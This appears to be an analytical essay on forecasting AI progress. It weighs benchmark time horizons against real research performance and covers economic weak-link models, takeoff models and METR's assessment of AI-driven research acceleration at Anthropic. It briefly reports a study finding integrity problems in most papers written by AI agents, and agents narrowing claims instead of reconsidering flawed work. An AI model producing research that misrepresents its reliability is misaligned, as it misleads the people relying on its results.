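Naam argues that data like OpenAI's contradict forecasts based on time horizons. Google has published similar data with one of its Gemini 4 models. The extrapolated time horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios for the original AI 2027 scenario were higher, at 111 and 114.

The essay also gives an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Agents at OpenAI would then finish tasks that take a person 12 minutes four times out of five, and longer tasks less often.

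That sounds very low for agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but the two figures are compatible. One can fit the curve that METR uses for time horizons to OpenAI's success rates, treating the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The results are:

| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
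| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, especially when it is used to estimate success on tasks much shorter than those in either group. But 16 minutes is close enough to 12 that Naam's arithmetic seems sound.

The choice of an 80% success threshold makes a large difference, though. At 50%, OpenAI's October figure is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models. Growth depends on the threshold too. The 50% time horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% time horizon hardly changed. Both time horizons come from the same four success rates. The 80% figure is so much lower because agents' success rate at OpenAI falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so tasks have to be much shorter before agents succeed at 80% of them.

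Naam records three objections to the comparison, one of which is that a capability index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. METR's direct measurements provide a check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If today's best models have the same ratio between the two, 27 hours at 50% becomes about five hours at 80%, which is still 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The conversion therefore explains little of the gap. Errors in METR's human times might explain some of it, but accounting for people's failed attempts would widen the gap, since ErnestScribbler found that this raises METR's time horizons by 28–47%.

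Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because for those Naam matched each company's figure with an estimate for that company's own models. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a November report on how far AI is speeding up its research.

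The most serious objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is really in another team's system, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a scoring program, so few of them should be like this. If a share $q$ of requests is impossible, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time overall must succeed on a higher share of the rest:

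$$\text{success needed on possible tasks} = \frac{0.8}{1-q}$$

Take an agent with a time horizon of four hours on possible tasks, whose odds of success double whenever a task is half as long. Adding impossible requests changes its measured time horizons as follows:

| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
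| 15% | 2 hours 48 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2 hours 24 minutes | None: success never reaches 80% |

A modest share of impossible requests could therefore produce most of a large gap at 80% while having little effect at 50%. A fair test would measure how often human researchers succeed at some of the same requests, since they would fail at the impossible ones too. OpenAI's standard of "without human intervention" may also be too strict, because a researcher who changes their mind can interrupt an agent that was doing well.

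Naam is right that time horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do unaided with everyday requests. The 50% comparison measures the gap better than the 80% one because impossible requests distort it less. A 12-fold gap is about 3.6 doublings, which would take 13 months at METR's rate or 18 at OpenAI's. That supports the milder criticism of forecasts, that the missing abilities arrive late. The almost flat 80% figure could be more worrying for forecasters, but only if better data show that it reflects unreliable agents rather than impossible tasks.

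### Choosing the next experiment

Success rates at OpenAI reflect many skills, including programming. Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of judgement separately. They call it experimental taste, meaning the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them once someone else has set the problem. They wrote eight new tasks based on real AI research, such as selecting training data and protecting models against malicious prompts. In each task, a person or model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carried them out. This agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model couldn't do better by being a better programmer. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

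Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and took the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. They then calculated

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{chip-hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

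Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given result. The quality of models' final results, compared with the experts', has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of accelerating.

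Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most used known methods with adjusted settings or combined several known methods. Some changed a method substantially, but none included a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this isn't evidence that models are less inventive than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

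The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at doubting their results. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training involves random choices. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. TasteVal's scores are quick to obtain and contain little noise, so this mistake probably did less harm there than it would in a project where each experiment takes weeks.

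Researchers also don't usually have a ready-made score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts had been able to see the score, so it is unclear whether hiding it would have hurt their results as much.

### Answering an open question

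Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each one to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data that differ from what it expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance of computing time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

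They gave the two papers a 2 and a 1. The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. Nine of the project's 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' early approaches.

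The agents gave too much weight to their early results. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables tried a few possible warning signals and, when they failed, argued that no such signal existed, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap".

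More feedback didn't fix the problem. Both agents could get reviews of their drafts from AI tools, and these reviews pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. An agent's own reviewing tool didn't accept its paper in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a good researcher would probably have started again. Both could have afforded to, since they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated both kinds as about equally important.

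Two papers are a very small sample, and the test has other weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on their research and used far more computing time than the agents. The agents had to produce a paper and weren't allowed to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Some of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether its own software had caused the failures, the project team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

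A comparison with TasteVal makes the result more convincing. Claude Opus 4.8 also took that test, and its compute multiplier was 0.84, close to that of the best experts, though with a wide margin of error. So the model chose experiments nearly as efficiently as an expert when it had a score to improve, but badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. The tests differ in other ways, but a general lack of research knowledge can't easily explain both results.

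### Choosing the question and doubting the answer

Even Kirgis and colleagues supplied the research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own and wrote five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody checked those reviews against human decisions, so the ratings are rough. The study concludes that such agents now most need to improve at forming questions that matter.

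The two judgement tasks described earlier, designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, support the same conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues included them because they bear on automating AI research. No model designed a useful evaluation, which requires working out what METR doesn't yet know about AI systems and would benefit from measuring. Scoring philosophical arguments requires deciding whether reasoning is sound when no experiment can settle it. Newsroom America doesn't report how many attempts the models made, or whether the evaluations judged "not useful" were near misses or hopeless ideas.

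Other evidence also suggests that agents have trouble producing results that others can trust. In December, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by nine AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). They found integrity problems in 114 of the papers, and only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. None of the 135 papers met all the criteria that scientists had set.

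These results agree fairly well. Agents match or beat experts at improving a score within a day or two, and they can do nearly all the engineering in a research project. They are much weaker at choosing the question, deciding what evidence would settle it, and suspecting that a result is wrong. OpenAI's 25% success rate for serving code is an exception, since engineers can usually test such code fairly quickly. The open-ended tests also set a higher standard. A model can do well on TasteVal by matching one expert's work over 40 chip-hours, but NeurIPS papers have to impress specialists after months of effort, and many human submissions also fail.

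The critics' case depends heavily on whether the weaker abilities are improving, and some are. On the four TasteVal tasks with a hidden score, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was more than nine times that of the older Opus 4.5, compared with eight times on the ordinary versions. Progress was therefore no slower when the score was hidden, as far as four tasks can show. The newer model was also better at judging its own work. It often tested its solutions on public data chosen to resemble the likely contents of the hidden test, while the older model mostly reused its training data, which was often a poor guide. Substantial changes to existing methods were rare in TasteVal before GPT-5.6 Sol and have become more common since.

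Models are improving more slowly at predicting how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it in October 2030. A researcher who predicts results well avoids spending weeks on experiments that won't work, so slow progress here could hold back research even if agents do everything else quickly.

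Nobody has yet tracked how well successive models choose research questions. The models METR tested in November were still poor at one version of the task, but a single test can't show how fast models are improving. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the new agents abandon a failing approach for a better one, forecasters will have some evidence that judgement improves along with the skills that benchmarks measure.

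## How much can one lagging ability hold back the economy?

If AI became excellent at research, accounting and design but stayed poor at plumbing and at calming angry customers, people would be richer, but perhaps not by much. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) gives the standard economic argument for this. It treats AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny, and combines this with the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that when productivity rises quickly in one sector, such as farming, its products become cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Sectors that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share of spending, so they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

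In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income long after machines do nearly everything. The few tasks left to people, which economists call weak links, are expensive because they are essential and scarce.

### The weak-link formula

The model calculates output from the amount of each task that gets done:

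$$Y = \Big(\sum_i a_i\, x_i^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

- $Y$ is total output.
- $x_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, counting today's amount as 1.
- $a_i$ is the task's weight, which equals its share of today's spending. The weights add up to 1.
- $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. If $r$ is negative, $\sigma$ is below 1, and no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another.

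With $r = -1$, the elasticity is one half and the formula becomes one divided by the sum of $a_i/x_i$. Suppose AI takes over half of all work, measured by what it costs today, and the other half doesn't change. If AI does ten times as much of its half, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times today's. If AI does an unlimited amount, the first term falls to zero and output doubles, so the tenfold increase already achieves most of the possible gain.

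In general, if a share $s$ of the work becomes free and instant, output rises at most $1/(1-s)$ times. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the version for any elasticity below 1:

$$\text{largest possible rise} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of work that becomes free | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
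| 2% (software's share of US output) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine-tenths | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at roughly one-third of US output, since about two-thirds of output goes to labour and they assume that half of this pays for thinking. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth bigger.

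A bottleneck always caps output in this model, but the cap can be very high. A tenfold rise spread over 20 years would mean growth of 12% a year. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). A one-off rise in output can therefore look like explosive growth while it lasts, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also points out.

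The size of the cap depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows well. Estimates of how easily machines replace labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.9. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates include firms' switching tasks from people to machines. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computing has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. This is good evidence for an elasticity below 1, but it comes from decades when computers could do little of people's thinking for them.

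### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that no one moves from the tasks AI takes over to the remaining ones, but many people would. Suppose people originally did everything, were equally good at every task and could switch at once. If AI took over half the work, each remaining task would get twice as many workers, and output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise fourfold instead of twofold. If AI took over nine-tenths, output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, warns that assuming workers can move this easily may give an aggressive estimate of AI's effects. An accountant needs years of training to become an electrician, so for the first few years the increase in output would probably be closer to the lower figure in each case.

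Firms would also try to remove the bottleneck. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, even though the rewards for improving a scarce one would be enormous. Robot companies, for example, pay for recordings of housework. Coey adds that the model gives each task entirely to people or to AI, when the two may share it. A repairer with AI advice still does the manual work but gets more of it done.

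Jones and Tonetti leave new goods out of their model. They keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as better ways of doing old ones, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. They admit that a model with new goods would be worth exploring. People might spend more on things that AI can make cheaply, which would weaken the bottleneck. This effect has limits because, as Conversable Economist notes, unlimited films and games don't create more land or natural resources.

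### How fast could growth speed up?

Jones and Tonetti turned the formula into a simulation in which machines improve, take over more tasks and help produce the ideas that improve them further. In one version, machines improve at the same rate as they have across American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

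Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still be doing the last tasks, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring old buildings and negotiating delicate deals, for several more decades. If machines never learn to do such work, or if law or custom reserves it for people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at it. But in the slower version of the simulation, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or leave 3% of tasks to people. A forecaster interested in 2040 therefore needs to know how quickly machines will take over the next tasks, and can mostly ignore whether people will keep a few forever.

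The 3.6-point gap comes from a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in past years. When they halved its estimated automation rates, the minimum gap between machines and workers fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also fitted the model to decades in which no machine could do much office work, which Coey thinks makes it a poor guide to AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that automation will come much earlier and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

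In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, and expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. One of his examples of a weak link is judgement. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### When one bad step ruins the rest

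A related argument concerns quality instead of quantity. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal that became brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. In the model's simplest form, making a product takes many steps, and the chance that it turns out right is the chance of each step going right, multiplied together. If a shop's deliveries each take ten steps and each step goes right 95% of the time, only about 60% of orders arrive as they should.

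The value of doing one step well therefore depends on all the others. Suppose a careful packer raises the success rate of packing from 90% to 99%. If the other nine steps each go right 95% of the time, about six more orders in every hundred succeed. If AI has made those nine steps perfect, the gain is nine orders in every hundred, so AI has made the packer's care more valuable. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor argues that automating some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links".

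O-ring production also gives firms a reason to avoid cheap but unreliable AI. An agent that gets one step right half the time will ruin half the orders, wasting the good work people put into the other steps. If those other steps are expensive, the agent's low price hardly matters.

Radiologists are the usual example of workers who gain from this. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it also has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages. But AI may take over all of a driver's job, and then wages fall.

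### Slow adoption

Weak links limit what the economy can gain even if every firm uses AI as well as possible. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that firms will take a long time to use it that well. Developers first have to turn a new ability into products, and then organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. The essay also counts electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

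The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electric motors existed in the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s, according to a summary of the argument. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts and belts, and each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Replacing the engine with a single electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

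Kapoor and Narayanan also looked at fields where mistakes are serious, including about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Use of generative AI in 2024 also seems to have been shallow. About 40% of American adults had used it, but Narayanan cites an estimate that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

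AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the wording of such questions can move answers by 10 to 15 years, which is too little to explain a 69-year gap. However, AI researchers have no special expertise in how quickly firms adopt new technology.

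### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than on cautious hospitals and courts. People can start using a chatbot without a budget, a training course or their employer's permission. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. The project also thinks that the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. If the laboratories can use AI to build much better AI, slow adoption elsewhere may not hold back AI's abilities.

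The reply is convincing about how quickly people start to use AI, but less convincing about how much output rises. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but the clinic still sees the same number of patients in the same rooms. The clinic has adopted a new tool without reorganizing its work, like the factory that replaced its steam engine but didn't move its machines.

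Revenue is better evidence of fast adoption, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't find useful. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against the idea that organisations need decades to find any serious use for AI. But that revenue is under 0.1% of world output, and it isn't evidence against the weak-link argument. Computing was also a huge and fast-growing business in the 1990s, and its share of income fell afterwards as it became abundant.

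### What the figures for 2026 can show

American employment figures show no sign of mass replacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). In May, the journalist Derek Thompson described GDP growth as average. Average growth counts against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, at least so far, because growth in that simulation starts at about twice the historical average.

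None of these figures can show a bottleneck. Unemployment would be low if AI did most of the work in many jobs and people did the rest, but also if AI could do very little or firms had hardly begun to use it. Weak hiring is just as ambiguous, since employers may be replacing new recruits with AI, waiting to see what it can do, or worrying about something else. Ordinary growth in GDP or national productivity fits all of these explanations too. A sudden jump in productivity would be more informative, because it would show that any bottleneck still allowed large gains.

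Figures for the separate stages of a job are more useful for detecting a bottleneck than call-centre headcounts, which don't show whether any remaining task is limiting the number of problems solved. Demirer and colleagues found that AI's gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. A bottleneck could explain this, but there are other possible explanations.

Wage data could help distinguish these explanations. If people are the scarce input, wages should rise for those who do the remaining tasks, especially in jobs where AI does most of the other tasks. Radiologists' pay and employment are both rising, as Thompson notes, but an ageing population also needs more scans. A fairer test would compare radiologists with doctors whose patients are ageing just as fast but whose work involves less AI.

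The most direct test is to remove the supposed bottleneck and see whether output rises. The software company that He and colleagues followed partly did this by bringing in AI reviewers, but the researchers counted code changes rather than finished products, so their study doesn't show whether customers got more from the company.

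## Do takeoff models fail because they rest on one kind of ability?

The weak-link formula gives the rise in output once AI has taken over a certain share of the work, whereas takeoff models try to predict when AI will reach that share. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and most models of it contain a feedback loop in which AI systems help to develop better ones. This loop makes the critics' objection more serious, because if AI is good at set problems but poor at something that research requires, the error in a takeoff model that ignores the difference will grow with each pass through the loop.

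### One quantity for every task

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, and counted it only if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority. The answer depends mainly on one quantity:

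$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

- Software means how efficiently the training methods use each operation. Doubling it is worth as much as doubling the number of operations.
- Operations per dollar rise as chips improve.
- Dollars spent are what a developer pays for computing in the largest training run.

Each step of the simulation has four parts:

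1. Calculate the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Read off the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess was 20% at $10^{32}$ operations with 2020 methods, and 100% at $10^{36}$.
3. Give AI that share of the work in the economy, in chip research and in software research, which raises all three quantities in the formula.
4. Start again with the new values.

Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that he interpolated between the two thresholds. Interpolating evenly on a logarithmic scale would mean that AI could do about 60% of tasks with $10^{34}$ operations.

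The 10,000-fold gap between the thresholds is a guess based on several rough comparisons. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size would make the gap about 100,000-fold. The relation between brain size and intelligence suggested a gap closer to 100-fold. If some tasks need training in which feedback takes months, the gap could exceed 100,000-fold. Davidson thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

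In a simple version of Davidson's model, developers took eight years to cross the gap without help from AI. They took five in the full simulation, and the median fell to three when Davidson varied the assumptions. Growth has been faster than he assumed. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better methods, then round the result down to tenfold. At that rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years even if AI did no research.

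The model puts proving a theorem and soothing a client on the same scale. It can easily account for an ability that lags but improves with more computation. If good judgement needs 100 times more effective compute than coding does, it arrives two years later at the present rate of growth. But Davidson acknowledges that the model includes software and computing power but not data or training environments, so it leaves out delays caused by a lack of the right data, such as the shortage of movement data that holds robots back.

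Davidson's model puts every cognitive ability on one scale, but it still includes a physical bottleneck. Machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks, and neither people nor AI can take those tasks over. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

### From time horizons to superhuman researchers

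The AI 2027 forecasters instead extended METR's time horizons to the point where AI could do all of a laboratory's coding. They then estimated how much that would speed up research, and how soon the faster research would lead to a superhuman researcher and then to superintelligence. Not all of them expected events to move so quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one considered the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and the lead forecaster's median for runaway progress had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario was published.

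A more detailed model followed in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 forecast had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. The path has three milestones:

- With an automated coder, a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
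- Superintelligence is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Time horizons can help forecast when the automated coder will arrive, but forecasters have to decide how long a horizon it needs and how fast horizons will grow. Small changes in the assumed growth make a large difference. Ten more doublings would raise METR's 27-hour horizon to about 14 working years. That would take 36 months at a steady 3.6 months per doubling, 23 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 57 months if each takes 10% more. METR's author warned in January that changing the parameter for this effect, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the model's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it. The project has since added two other ways of dating the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers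 and the other on AI companies' revenue.

The model includes judgement, under the name "research taste", in the step from automated coder to superhuman researcher. Taste is a separate quantity from coding ability, so a company can have perfect coders that still choose poor experiments. The criticism that takeoff models rest on one kind of ability therefore doesn't apply to this one. But the model uses a single number for taste to cover choosing experiments, choosing the question and doubting a good result. Only choosing experiments has a measured trend, and agents have been much weaker at the other two.

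### The latest forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August the most bullish of them had put even odds on a superhuman researcher before 2029. They used several methods:

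| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match today's estimated speed-up | February 2027 |

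Much of the data behind these methods comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The full model gives the earliest date because it is the only one that includes AI speeding up its own development from now on.

Others have also revised their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast was a report that METR published on 5 November.

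### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. They then compared the growth of Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

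Anthropic's models have risen on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable analytic choices, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

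Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR limits the claim to what it calls "well specified tasks". The finding therefore concerns problem-solving ability almost by definition. "Twice as fast" also depends partly on the scale, because the points on a capability index have no natural spacing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck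 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and thinks Anthropic has reached dramatic acceleration. The company's policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause.

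### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of 0.9), the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

Anthropic's code output gives some support. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from the company's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. It is also doubtful that each line is worth as much as before, since Demirer and colleagues found that large increases in code led to much smaller increases in released software.

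Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers a rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli relies on a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives as

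$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is computing power for research. Doubling the labour alone makes software progress about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast.

In Greenblatt's fuller model, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power would by itself multiply the overall pace by 1.24. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. That conclusion depends on a guess about how many chips Anthropic devotes to experiments, which the company hasn't published.

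The size of the gain in labour is just as uncertain. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious figure of seven, which would explain most of METR's estimate. But Tadepalli then calculated that a sevenfold speed-up implies Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers would accept losing only 40% of staff or 30% of computing power instead, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

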